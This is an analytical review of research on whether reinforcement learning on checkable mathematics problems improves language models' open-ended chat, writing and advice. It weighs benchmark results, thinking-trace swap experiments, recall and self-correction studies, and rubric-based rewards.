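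Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, gave lower scores than the first judge but the same ranking, with 8.9 on AlpacaEval for the mathematics run and 21.9 for the chat run. It did not score the base model. If the base model's score under Gemini were between 0 and the 4.3 it got from the first judge, the spillover would be between 26% and 41%. Longer answers do not explain the chat run's lead. With style control, it still led the mathematics run on Arena-Hard by 77.0 to 62.8.

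At face value, the results for the base models support the reasoning account. Training only on competition problems gave about half the benefit of training on chat.

### Learning to answer at all

Much of that benefit may have little to do with reasoning, because both kinds of training also had to teach a base model to behave more like an assistant. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the 4B base model's responses ran on until they hit the length limit, compared with 3.2% after mathematics training. A judge will presumably mark down responses that run on like this, and a model can learn to end its responses without getting better at reasoning.

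The timing also fits this explanation. After one pass through the mathematics problems, the model had made about half of its eventual gain on MATH500, but its AlpacaEval score was only 3.0, lower than before training. The AlpacaEval score reached 27.2 by the fifth pass, and the last ten passes added 2.7 points. Yin and colleagues think the scores after one pass mostly reflect how quickly each run learned the response format.

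Suppose, for illustration, that learning to behave like an assistant accounted for 20 AlpacaEval points of the gain in each run. The remaining gain would be 5.6 points in the mathematics run and 36.9 in the chat run, and the spillover (the mathematics gain as a share of the chat gain) would fall from 45% to 15%.

This is close to the 17% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which needed no such preparation. But the Llama result is weaker evidence than it looks, because mathematics training barely improved that model's mathematics either, raising its MATH500 score from 43.6 to 46.8. There may have been little new reasoning to carry over. The ideal test would take a competent assistant, as this one did, and make it much better at mathematics.

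In a separate study, *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the older Qwen2.5-3B-Base on 10,000 open-ended prompts with a reward model. Its average on five tests of answering and following instructions rose from 9.6 to 28.8. The same training raised the average of Alibaba's own assistant version of the model only from 29.3 to 33.7. A finished assistant apparently already has most of what a base model gains from direct training.

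Jiang and colleagues also trained the base model on 10,000 mathematics problems with a verifier, and its open-ended average reached 22.6. That is a spillover of 68%, although some of these tests measure whether an answer follows explicit instructions, which can partly be checked automatically. Practice alone was not enough to produce this gain, since the average rose only to 11.0 when the researchers gave random rewards for answers to open-ended prompts.

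The mathematics runs improved reasoning somewhat. In Yin's experiment, the share of MATH500 problems that the model got wrong through faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to 19.6%, while formatting errors were rare throughout. It remains unclear whether this improvement made the model's chat answers much better.

### More prompts or more training

Yin and colleagues also varied the number of chat prompts. With 1,000, the reward-model run scored 34.8 on AlpacaEval, between the 29.9 and 35.1 that the verifier runs scored with 5,000 prompts. Its score rose to 46.4 with 3,000 chat prompts and 61.2 with 5,000. Its MATH500 score rose only slightly, from 76.4 to 78.6 to 79.2.

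A model can thus match the verifier runs' open-ended quality after a small amount of chat training, which is another reason to suspect that the models in those runs mostly learned the basics. In the same experiment that showed a 45% spillover, 5,000 mathematics problems were worth fewer than 1,000 chat prompts, so the exchange rate, a measure Pfau proposed, was worse than five to one.

The improvement from more chat prompts could come from longer training rather than the prompts themselves, because every run made 15 passes through its prompts. The 1,000-prompt run made 15 updates, each a round of sampling about a thousand answers and learning from them, while the 3,000-prompt run made 30 and the 5,000-prompt run made 60. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison cannot separate the effect of data from that of computing power.

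At intermediate checkpoints, the 5,000-prompt run scored 42.4 after 20 updates and 45.1 after 40. The 3,000-prompt run scored 46.4 after 30, so with similar amounts of training the smaller pool did at least as well. Longer training could therefore explain most of the apparent benefit of extra prompts. But this comparison rests on single runs, and the 16-point jump between the 40th and 60th updates is suspiciously large. The researchers repeated only one configuration, the half-mathematics, half-chat run, which scored 52.5 and 54.0 on AlpacaEval.

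The spillover also depends on when training stops. It fell from 62% after ten passes to 45% after fifteen, because the chat run was still improving and the mathematics run was not.

More training on checkable problems does not seem to close the gap. Other researchers trained General-Reasoner-4B from the same base model, using a verifier and about 230,000 mixed-subject questions. That is 46 times as many prompts as the mathematics run used, but the model scored almost the same, with 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scaling up RLVR. Still, the result looks more like the one-off improvement possible under the data account than the continuing gains expected under the reasoning account.

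### What the chat runs added

The chat runs added prompts and a reward model, but no new human-written answers, and nobody rated anything during training. Their lead should therefore not be credited to new human data.

People's earlier judgements still influenced training through the reward model, so the result supports the claim that a model can learn something from judgements about open-ended answers that it cannot learn from a verifier. But with the same reward model, the AlpacaEval score reached 34.8 in the shortest run and 61.2 in the longest, so the later gains came from reusing the same judgements.

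The effect of fine-tuning on example answers depended heavily on the examples. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on 5,000 conversations from UltraChat, a synthetic dataset, and its AlpacaEval score fell to 2.6 and its MATH500 score to 46.2. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned their base model on 10,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and raised its open-ended average from 9.6 to 26.7, most of the gain achieved by training with the reward model.

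Transfer from chat to mathematics was stronger than transfer from mathematics to chat. Chat training raised MATH500 scores by 7.6 points, 93% of the 8.2-point gain from mathematics training. On AIME, a harder competition, it produced 61% of the gain from mathematics training. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. Yin and colleagues suggest that chat training may transfer well to mathematics because a good reward model already captures something about correctness and sound reasoning.

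The models from the chat and mathematics runs ended within a point of each other on MATH500 but 31 points apart on AlpacaEval. The reasoning that MATH500 measures therefore does not explain the difference in their chat answers.

### Does better reasoning help a model learn from chat?

Toner guessed that a model that reasons well would need only a little data in each new area. If so, a model trained on mathematics first should benefit more from chat training afterwards. Yin and colleagues tried this order, with 5,000 prompts at each stage. The resulting model scored 83.2 on MATH500, the best of their 4B reinforcement-learning runs. On Arena-Hard it scored 80.3, about the same as the model trained only on chat. On AlpacaEval it scored 48.8, well below the chat-only model's 61.2.

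There is no sign here that reasoning and chat training amplify each other, so d in the previous section's equation looks like zero or less. However, the improvement in mathematics was modest, and Toner had in mind models with far more reasoning training that learn from carefully chosen data. Training on mathematics after chat did not help chat either. It lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2 and left the Arena-Hard score almost unchanged.

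### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on mathematics

Mathematics training can also make a model worse at other things, though this seems to depend on the training method. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on a set of 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. The other learned by supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's thinking traces, excluding those that led to wrong answers.

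Both copies became far better at mathematics. Their average on four mathematics tests rose from 27.7 to 53.8 with reinforcement learning and to 49.8 with fine-tuning. On four tests that the researchers call "non-reasoning", the two methods had opposite effects:

| Test | Before | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on thinking traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (conversational questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
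| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| IFEval (obeying checkable instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval (recognising false content) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

In one example, when asked for a resignation email with a few formatting requirements, the reinforcement-learning model wrote a conventional email, while the fine-tuned model produced thousands of tokens of repetitive reasoning about what the instructions meant. Fine-tuning also shifted the original model's word choices much more than reinforcement learning did. However, the fine-tuning run used a learning rate 50 times higher, which may account for some of that shift.

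Huan and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning on mathematics generalises well is too generous for stories and advice. All four of their "non-reasoning" tests have answers that a program can score, and most of the gain came from one test, CoQA. They measure transfer as the average proportional gain on the other tests divided by the same average for mathematics, much like the ratio Leech proposed, and get 29%. Without CoQA, where the starting score was so low that an 18-point rise nearly tripled it, the figure is about 5%. The score on the instruction test, the closest of the four to what an assistant does, rose by 0.8 points.

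The better-supported finding is that reinforcement learning did little damage, at least in this experiment. One exception is DAPO-Qwen-32B, a larger model trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning, which was among the more than 20 existing models the researchers also tested. It scored 59.8 on the instruction test, against 83.8 for its base model.

Damage from fine-tuning also makes it harder to interpret another result that seems to count against spillover. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) compared well-known mathematics-trained models of seven or eight billion parameters with models they had trained on chat requests using a reward model. The chat-trained models scored 10 to 25 points higher on average across three chat tests and one creative writing test. But several of the mathematics models, including OpenThinker2-7B and the smaller models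 that DeepSeek derived from R1, had been fine-tuned on thinking traces. Their poor chat may be due as much to forgetting during fine-tuning as to any failure of mathematics training to improve chat. Further chat training improved OpenThinker2-7B somewhat, but Bhaskar and colleagues report that it still trailed their own models.

### Law, medicine and finance

Some questions have definite answers but need a different kind of thinking from mathematics. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the gains from reinforcement learning carry over to them. It first compared 18 openly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, using 16 tests covering mathematics, code, law, medicine, finance and fact-checking. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the areas each model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere, though changes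 outside the training areas ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24.

Because those models differed in many ways, the researchers ran their own experiment. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already taught to reason and trained separate copies on 40,000 problems in mathematics, code, or other subjects that require a lot of knowledge. The mathematics copy gained 3.13 points on mathematics and lost 1.81 on everything else. It improved at code but got worse on the legal, medical and financial group of tests.

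This result is weaker evidence against broad transfer than it appears, because the copy trained on knowledge-heavy questions also got worse on the knowledge-heavy tests. Since direct training failed too, the failure of mathematics training is little evidence that mathematics is a poor substitute for it. The model had also had a lot of reasoning training already, so mathematics had less to add.

When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics run on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the model's overall score outside mathematics rose by only 1.41 points. Accuracy on medical exam questions rose from 20.1% to 53.5%, while accuracy on MBPP, a programming test, fell from 56.1% to 39.5%. Competition problems do not teach medicine, so the model had probably become better at presenting medical knowledge it already had. Hu and colleagues emphasise that the gap between mathematics and other areas was about the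 same as for the first model. However, the first model got worse outside mathematics, whereas this one improved by about 6 points in mathematics and 1 point elsewhere.

None of these 16 tests involves open-ended writing or advice, so they measure only whether reasoning carries over between subjects, which the stronger version of the reasoning account requires. On this evidence, it carries over fairly well between mathematics and code but unreliably to other subjects.

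### Larger models

There is little evidence on whether larger models transfer better. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, spillover was slightly lower for the 8B model than for the 4B model on AlpacaEval and clearly lower on Arena-Hard. That may be because the 8B model started out as a better assistant and had less to learn about answering requests. Hu and colleagues used tests with fixed answers to compare smaller and larger members of several model families, up to 32 billion parameters, and found no clear trend towards better transfer. In one family trained on mathematics, the 7B model gained 8.4 points in other areas and the 32B model gained nothing. DAPO-Qwen-32B's lower scores show that a larger model can still get worse at other tasks. None of these studies repeats the full comparison of prompts and rewards on a model close to the size of the leading commercial ones.

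Results from small models may well understate how much reasoning can improve open-ended answers. A small model may reason better about advice and still lack the facts to make it good. A larger model has retained more about careers, law or storytelling, so it has more knowledge to reason with. But it may have learned from so many examples of good advice in pretraining that extra reasoning adds little.

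Yin's main runs were also limited by how little training they used, about 61,000 model responses each, which is tiny by commercial standards. The models ran in a mode without long thinking traces, and their typical solutions to MATH500 problems were no more than about 560 tokens. If RLVR helps mainly by teaching a model to plan, check and revise at length before answering, this experiment could not have detected that benefit.

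How much better reasoning helps also depends on the request. Listing affordable hotels in Hong Kong does not take much reasoning, and a judge can prefer one list to another because it is clearer. Better reasoning might help far more with choosing between two laboratory experiments, or with advising someone whose mortgage rules out the obvious career change.

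## How much of a better answer comes from better thinking

Yin and colleagues' experiment did not show how much a good thinking trace improves an open-ended answer. Comparing a strong thinking model with a weak one does not show this either, because the strong model is usually also better at writing the answer. Li, Pang and Yu separated the effect of the thinking from that of the answer-writing by having one model think and another answer (*RLVR Training of LLMs Does Not Improve Thinking Ability for General QA*, 2026).

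### One model thinks, another answers

The experiment used three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. One model reads the question and writes a thinking trace. A second model receives the question and the trace, as though it had written the trace itself, and writes only the final answer. With three models in each role, there are nine combinations.

The researchers scored each combination on 200 of the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and on the 805 requests in AlpacaEval 2, with a Llama model as the judge. These are the percentages of correct answers on MATH:

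| Model that wrote the trace | 1.7B answers | 4B answers | 8B answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 67.0 | 70.0 | 66.0 |
| 4B | 75.0 | 77.0 | 77.5 |
| 8B | 82.5 | 83.0 | 83.5 |

And these are the win rates on AlpacaEval:

| Model that wrote the trace | 1.7B answers | 4B answers | 8B answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 45.98 | 53.67 | 61.19 |
| 4B | 49.82 | 59.29 | 63.17 |
| 8B | 56.59 | 63.92 | 67.73 |

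On MATH, giving the smallest model the largest model's trace raises its score from 67.0 to 82.5. Having the largest model also write the answer adds only 1 point. On AlpacaEval, giving the smallest model the largest model's trace raises the win rate from 45.98 to 56.59, and having the largest model also write the answer raises it to 67.73.

How much credit thinking gets depends on which upgrade comes first. On AlpacaEval, the better trace adds 10.61 points when the small model answers, but only 6.54 when the large model does. A fair way to split the gain is to average over both orders:

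thinking's share = ½ · [(gain from the trace, small model answering) + (gain from the trace, large model answering)] / total gain

This gives ½ · (15.5 + 17.5) / 16.5, or 100%, for MATH and ½ · (10.61 + 6.54) / 21.75, or about 39%, for AlpacaEval. Using log-odds instead of percentages doesn't change the AlpacaEval figure.

These shares are rough. With 200 problems, each MATH score has a standard error of about 3 points, so "all of the gain" means "nearly all". The AlpacaEval share also varies with model size. Thinking accounts for 36% of the improvement from 1.7B to 4B and 54% from 4B to 8B.

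### What the split measures

The other 61% of the AlpacaEval gain came from having a larger model write the answer. A larger model retains more from pretraining, so this gain is not the same as a gain from more human input.

The large model may also reason without writing anything down. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers had found Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku planning ahead internally while writing a poem, whereas the much smaller Gemma-2-2B improvised on the same task. The 39% could therefore be too low as an estimate of what reasoning contributes, because some of the credit for answering may belong to reasoning. It could also be too high, because a large model's trace can contain facts that the small model lacks, and some of the credit for thinking may belong to that knowledge.

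A simpler weakness of the MATH result is that a complete trace for a mathematics problem usually contains the solution, so the second model may only have to copy it. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) finds that borrowed traces sometimes help through such copying, and warns that tests with complete traces can overstate how much reasoning one model passes to another.

Li and colleagues also measured how much a single model's answers depend on its traces, sampling eight traces per question and eight answers per trace. On MATH, fewer than 5% of answers differed in correctness from the majority for their trace. For the 1.7B model on a typical question from ExpertQA, a set of questions from experts in many fields, average answer quality varied between traces about 0.65 times as much as individual answers varied within a trace. With eight answers per trace, chance alone would produce a ratio of about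 0.35, so the true ratio is probably nearer 0.55.

The experiments don't fully support the paper's title, because the grids compare models of different sizes, not one model before and after RLVR. Nobody directly tested whether RLVR improves thinking about open-ended questions, which would have meant answering them with traces from both before and after mathematics training.

### Training improves the answers more than the thinking

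Li and colleagues next trained models directly on open-ended questions, using a reward model called ArmoRM, and then swapped thinking traces between the old and new versions of each model. If training improved the thinking, the old version should write better answers when given the new version's traces. The table gives the change in ArmoRM's score relative to the untrained model, with the share due to thinking averaged over both orders as before. UltraFeedback is a broad collection of instructions.

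| Model and questions | New thinking, old answering | Old thinking, new answering | Both new | Thinking's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, ExpertQA | +0.4% | +16.6% | +18.5% | 6% |
| Same, with another learning algorithm | +1.4% | +22.7% | +27.7% | 11% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, UltraFeedback | +0.3% | +9.3% | +8.0% | −6% |
| Qwen3-4B, ExpertQA | −0.2% | +15.0% | +15.6% | 1% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B, ExpertQA | +6.9% | +19.3% | +29.7% | 29% |
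| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, ExpertQA | +11.4% | +15.8% | +25.4% | 41% |

Training barely changed how useful the Qwen3 models' thinking was. In the first row, the untrained model answering from the trained model's traces beat the untrained model using its own traces in 53% of comparisons, about what chance would give. The trained model answering from the untrained model's traces won every time. Training improved the thinking of the Hunyuan and DeepSeek models, though less than their answering.

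The paper contrasts this with mathematics, where it attributes most of the gain from training to better thinking, but its own numbers put thinking's share at only about half. Training on MATH raised Qwen3-1.7B from 55.0% to 64.2%. New thinking with old answering reached 62.6%, and old thinking with new answering reached 62.45%. One possible reason is that the researchers capped traces at 2,047 tokens, so a trace for a hard problem might stop before reaching the solution, and the model would have to finish solving the problem in its answer.

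ArmoRM also supplied both the training reward and the evaluation score. If training mostly taught the models to write in a style that ArmoRM scores highly, the table would overstate how much they improved at answering and understate the importance of thinking.

### Training the thinking first

Reinforcement learning normally adjusts the trace and the answer together. Li and colleagues think the trace stagnates because improving the answer directly is an easier way to earn reward. Their remedy, START, has two stages. In the first, the model writes a trace and an answer as usual and the reward model scores the result, but the update applies only to the trace:

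update ∝ A · Σᵢ mᵢ ∇ log π(tokenᵢ), where mᵢ = 1 for tokens in the trace and 0 for tokens in the answer

Here A measures how much better the response scored than the model's other attempts at the same question, and ∇ log π is the direction that makes a token more likely. The second stage removes the restriction and trains both parts.

On ExpertQA, the first stage made the reasoning traces more useful. When the old model used them to write its answers, the reward rose by 0.0046, compared with 0.0007 for traces from ordinary training. The stage did not fully separate reasoning from answering, because the same parameters produce both. The model's answering also improved, by 0.0055, even though this stage did not train on answer tokens.

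After both stages, START's answers beat those from ordinary training in 59% of comparisons on ExpertQA (65% with the second algorithm) and 61% on UltraFeedback. The gain in reward was small. On ExpertQA, ordinary training had raised the reward from 0.1842 to 0.2182, and START raised it to 0.2201. A model can therefore learn to think better about open-ended questions, but in this experiment better thinking added little to what it had already gained by improving its answers.

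### Adding thinking while human input stays fixed

A cleaner test of reasoning is to train two copies of a model with the same human input and let only one of them think. Bhaskar and colleagues, whose comparison with mathematics-trained models came up earlier, did this in their main experiment. They trained pairs of Llama and Qwen models with seven or eight billion parameters on about 7,500 real requests from chatbot users. One model in each pair wrote a thinking trace before its answer, and the other answered directly. A reward model trained on human preferences scored the final answers.

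Both models received the same requests and learned from scores based on the same human judgements. They were also the same size, which removes the main problem with the grids. In the equation given earlier, human input and model size stay fixed while reasoning varies.

In most pairs, both models first learned from about 6,000 example answers by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The thinking model's examples also included reasoning traces that Gemini wrote on request, so it had some extra synthetic data. The last two pairs in the table avoid this problem because they skipped the examples. Each cell gives the score without thinking, then with it.

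| Starting model | Chat | Creative writing | PopQA (little-known facts) | MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base, with examples | 32.1 → 35.4 | 84.2 → 80.9 | 24.5 → 30.3 | 61.2 → 61.7 |
| Qwen base, with examples | 31.0 → 34.7 | 60.9 → 65.7 | 24.4 → 22.8 | 72.8 → 67.3 |
| Llama assistant, with examples | 35.8 → 44.0 | 83.6 → 84.3 | 31.8 → 34.0 | 71.7 → 70.0 |
| Qwen assistant, with examples | 31.8 → 39.2 | 72.6 → 75.6 | 21.9 → 22.5 | 73.1 → 71.5 |
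| Llama base, no examples | 9.8 → 15.6 | 47.5 → 49.0 | 29.5 → 31.2 | 55.2 → 56.2 |
| Qwen base, no examples | 23.5 → 29.0 | 50.7 → 54.0 | 25.2 → 24.2 | 71.9 → 71.8 |

Bhaskar and colleagues report that thinking adds 3 to 7 points on chat tests and 1 to 3 points on other tasks, such as creative writing and general knowledge. The chat gain, which averages 5.7 points, is well supported because it appears in all six pairs and is just as large without Gemini's examples. Creative writing improved in five of the six pairs, with an average gain of 1.7 points across all six. The evidence for a gain in general knowledge is weaker, since thinking raised PopQA scores by an average of 1.3 points but lowered MMLU-Redux scores by 1.2.

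This is the best evidence so far that thinking itself improves open-ended answers. The effect is moderate, though, and it would have to be large for the reasoning account to be right. The Llama assistant scored 10.1 on chat before this training. Examples and reinforcement learning without thinking raised its score to 35.8, and thinking added 8.2 points, about a quarter of the total gain.

The quality of the reward model mattered more than thinking did. When the researchers repeated the first pair with ArmoRM, the reward model that Li and colleagues used, thinking raised the chat score from 8.8 to 14.8. With Skywork-V2, a reward model of the same size trained on more carefully curated data, thinking raised it from 33.1 to 39.0. Switching from ArmoRM to Skywork-V2 added about 24 points, compared with about 6 from thinking. With ArmoRM, thinking lowered the creative writing score from 71.2 to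 63.3.

These results are compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that traces stagnated. Their Qwen3 models could already think before training began, so the swap tests measured only whether the thinking improved. Bhaskar and colleagues started with models that did not normally think before answering, and compared having a trace with having none. A model could gain a lot from its first competent traces and little from later refinements.

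### Planning and working out what someone needs

A trace gives a model room to decide what an answer should cover before it starts writing.

Speculation about who the user was or what they wanted appeared in 55% of traces after ordinary training and 90% after START. Mentions of how to present the answer rose from 61% to 92%. For a question about the rights of an accused person, the START model's trace included a plan to list each right with its legal basis and keep the language simple enough for a student. But the model that counted these cases accepted any mention of presentation, even an intention to be concise, so the counts are weak evidence of how good the plans were.

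Bhaskar and colleagues saw a similar change in the Llama assistant. Before reinforcement learning, it tended to outline sections in order in its reasoning traces. Afterwards, it more often listed the constraints first, grouped related ideas and revised earlier parts of the plan. Many good writers work this way, but nobody tested whether these habits caused the better answers.

Researchers have had mixed results from adding planning to models. *ConWriter* (2026), which describes a system for writing long stories, reports that planning and memory tools help models whose stories otherwise drift but can hinder a model that already plans well.

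The most careful test of what plans contribute comes from image generation. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, 2026) kept the image generator fixed and replaced its thinking text with alternatives. A single sentence naming the subject and a few identifying details worked as well as the full plan. The thinking text helped mainly when it was unclear what the generator should draw. Generating an image is very different from writing advice, but if the same is true of advice, the useful part of a reasoning trace may be working out what the person is really asking, while the outline adds little.

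Thinking does not reliably help models understand people, either. *PerSo* (2026) tested Qwen-3.5 models on conversations in which one person tries to persuade another. Thinking raised the largest model's accuracy at reading emotions from 41.0% to 48.75%, but lowered a mid-sized model's accuracy at reading intentions from 73.75% to 66.5%. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that on questions about what other people believe or want, errors were concentrated in the longest reasoning traces. The paper's explanation is that long reasoning often overwrites a correct first impression, though harder questions may also produce longer traces. In *JaleesBench* (2026), a test of spiritual counsel, turning thinking on made almost no difference for three models.

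### Recalling stored knowledge

Good advice often depends on facts that a model has stored but fails to recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could produce it when given the passage that originally preceded it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them in reverse. A model might name the club where Oasis played its first gig, for example, but fail to name the band that first played there.

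The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts, but could not directly recall about a quarter to a third of them. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they could not otherwise recall. With thinking, they got only 5–20% of the facts they had not stored right, so thinking mostly helped them remember answers rather than work them out.

This may also partly explain why larger answering models did better in the grids. Across Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored fell from 85% at one billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. A trace can help a small model retrieve facts it has stored, but it cannot supply many that the model has not stored unless a larger model wrote the trace.

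In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why thinking helps with such simple questions by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On one set of factual questions, accuracy was 20.6% without thinking, 26.2% with the repeated phrase and 27.9% with ordinary traces. On another set, the figures were 45.7%, 55.4% and 56.9%. Much of the benefit on a single attempt apparently came from extra computation before the answer, or from simply being in thinking mode, rather than from the trace's content.

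The content of the reasoning mattered too, especially when the model had many attempts. The model got the tenth king of Nepal wrong when it answered without thinking, but reached the right name when it listed the kings in order in its reasoning trace. The researchers extracted the related facts from such traces, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking switched off. The model did better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length.

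A model can also mislead itself by recalling false facts. On the second set of questions, 71.1% of traces whose facts were all correct led to a right answer, compared with 32.2% of those containing a false one. Harder questions explain some of that gap, but a smaller gap remained between traces for the same question. A model that misremembers a rule about redundancy pay while thinking may base its career advice on the mistake.

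Models also don't automatically use their thinking well to recall what they know. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that four reasoning models recalled more when explicitly told to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics. RLVR on factual questions could teach them to recall better. This makes training on checkable factual questions, rather than competition mathematics, a plausible way to improve advice.

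### Self-correction

Training on checkable problems seems to strengthen self-correction more than any other habit. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) examined 15,282 responses to checkable questions. Depending on the test, 21–55% of responses from thinking models contained a self-correction, compared with 3–15% from ordinary assistants. On tests of mathematics and general knowledge, explicit planning was about equally common in both kinds of model.

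Text responses with a self-correction were right 12 percentage points more often than those without. When one thinking model attempted the same mathematics problems eight times each, the difference was 27 points. The second difference is still only a correlation, but differences in problem difficulty don't fully explain it, because the model attempted the same problems repeatedly.

Models seem to check their work and backtrack much less when they write. *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that traces for writing tasks consisted mainly of planning, with hardly any checking or backtracking. It also found that thinking versions of three open models scored only about 1% higher than their non-thinking counterparts on two writing tests, compared with 7–11% higher on MATH500. Such comparisons may understate the value of reasoning, because a model with thinking switched off can still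 reason in its answer. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that when researchers told such models more firmly to give only the answer, accuracy on free-response questions fell by about 15 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues built examples of self-correction to test whether it could improve writing. One model drafted an answer and a second criticised it against a rubric. The first model then rewrote the criticism as its own second thoughts and revised the draft. The researchers kept only revisions that raised the score, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 3,000 of the resulting traces and answers.

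Training on reasoning traces with added self-correction raised the model's score on WritingBench, a writing test, from 71.8 to 80.7. Training on the same final answers without the traces gave 76.7, so the traces seem to have added 4 points. But training on ordinary traces from a larger thinking model, with no added self-correction, gave 78.8, so learning to self-correct may itself have added only about 2 points. Most of the useful revisions on this test made the writing clearer, fuller or more coherent, and about a fifth corrected facts or logic.

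The original model was already very good at mathematics, scoring 96.4% on MATH500 with thinking on. It still gained from examples of how to check and revise a piece of writing. The data account would predict this gain, because the examples were new training material for a non-verifiable task, but models had written the drafts, the criticism and the rubrics.

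## How much human judgement and human prose open-ended training needs

The data account depends on new material from people, not models. Researchers can test it by removing human input from training or adding more, and seeing how the models' writing changes.

### Preference judgements

Preference datasets take less labour than their size suggests. A labeller who ranks K answers to one prompt produces K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons. Counted this way, the InstructGPT labellers' rankings amounted to roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. If developers release a reward model, other people can train with it without collecting new ratings.

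Jiang and colleagues did this with Skywork-Reward-V2, which in September 2025 ranked first on RewardBench, a test of reward models. They also tried using GPT-4o-mini's preferences instead, having it pick the best and worst of five answers to each prompt. They trained on 10,000 of these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preferences without a separate reward model. The 3B assistant's open-ended average rose from 29.3 to 33.1 with GPT-4o-mini's choices and to 33.7 with Skywork. The 7B assistant's rose from 41.0 to 44.0 with GPT-4o-mini's choices and to 44.5 with Skywork.

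The model's choices did nearly as well, although the comparison is loose because the two training algorithms differ. GPT-4o-mini's preferences presumably come largely from ratings that OpenAI had collected earlier. The experiment therefore suggests only that developers can go for a while without collecting new human judgements.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric packs a few opinions into a form that a model can apply thousands of times. Suppose a model is learning to give career advice, and a request comes from someone who is bored at work and has a mortgage. The model writes several answers, and the reward for each is the weighted share of rubric items that the judge marks as met. Here is an invented example with two answers:

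| Item | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the person's stated reason for boredom | 4 | met | met |
| Suggests a way to try different work before leaving | 3 | not met | met |
| Names a concrete first step | 1 | met | met |
| Avoids recommending resignation without asking about savings | 2 | met | not met |
| Reward | | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Training then compares each reward with the group's average, which is 0.75 here. Answer B is above average, so training makes similar answers more likely, even though B tells someone with a mortgage to resign without asking about savings. If the last item had a weight of 4, A would score 0.75 and B 0.67, and training would favour A. Even when a rubric contains very little human input, a single number in it can decide what the model learns.

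Experts would need a long time to write a separate rubric for every prompt, but a model can do it, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) gives a model an expert evaluator's critiques and scores of short stories, and prompts it to write a rubric that would let a cheaper, weaker grader reproduce the scores. The weak grader can be too generous or too harsh overall, as long as it agrees with the expert about which stories in a group are better.

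Other groups have used *Rubrics as Rewards* as a baseline. In Jiang's experiments, GPT-4o-mini applied checklists of this kind, and the 3B base model's open-ended average rose from 9.6 to 28.3, half a point lower than with Skywork. For the 7B model, the two averages differed by a tenth of a point.

### A model that judges its own stories

*Rubric Curriculum RL* also removes the outside judge. The researchers first checked that Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B were better at recognising a good story than at writing one. Each model wrote N stories for a prompt, compared every pair and chose a favourite. GPT-5.2 judged the favourites to be better, on average, than the model's stories overall, even at N = 2. The gap grew with N and was larger for the larger model.

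The training then tries to turn this taste into better writing. A frozen copy of the starting model compares eight stories in pairs on one criterion, such as whether the plot has a clear structure. A story's score on that criterion is the share of the other seven that it beats. Every 100 training steps, a new criterion joins the list and takes half the weight:

reward = ½ · (score on the newest criterion) + ½ · (average score on the older criteria)

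The researchers specified the criteria by hand, 13 in all. Nobody wrote example stories or rated any during training.

Adding criteria matters because training on a fixed set eventually stops improving the stories. When the researchers trained on only one criterion, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell. With a full but fixed rubric, the training reward rose almost to its maximum while the win rate against the starting model levelled off at about 55–65%. The conference abstract of *Rubric Curriculum RL* says that baselines "plateau or collapse" within a few hundred steps. With the new method, the model kept improving past 1,000 steps and reached a win rate of 73.9%.

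Those win rates come from GPT-5.2's judgements, but human readers agreed. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's overall 70.5% of the time. The results were weaker on another writing test judged by Claude 4.5 Opus, which preferred the trained model's stories in 59.2% of comparisons but gave them a slightly lower average rubric score than the starting model's, 40.0 against 40.8.

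The researchers also tried the method on HealthBench, a test of health conversations. The method improved the starting model's score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for the *Rubrics as Rewards* baseline and 13.5% for a separate rubric for each question. On a subset whose criteria several medical professionals had validated, the improvements were, in the same order, 25.4%, 7.5% and 10.5%.

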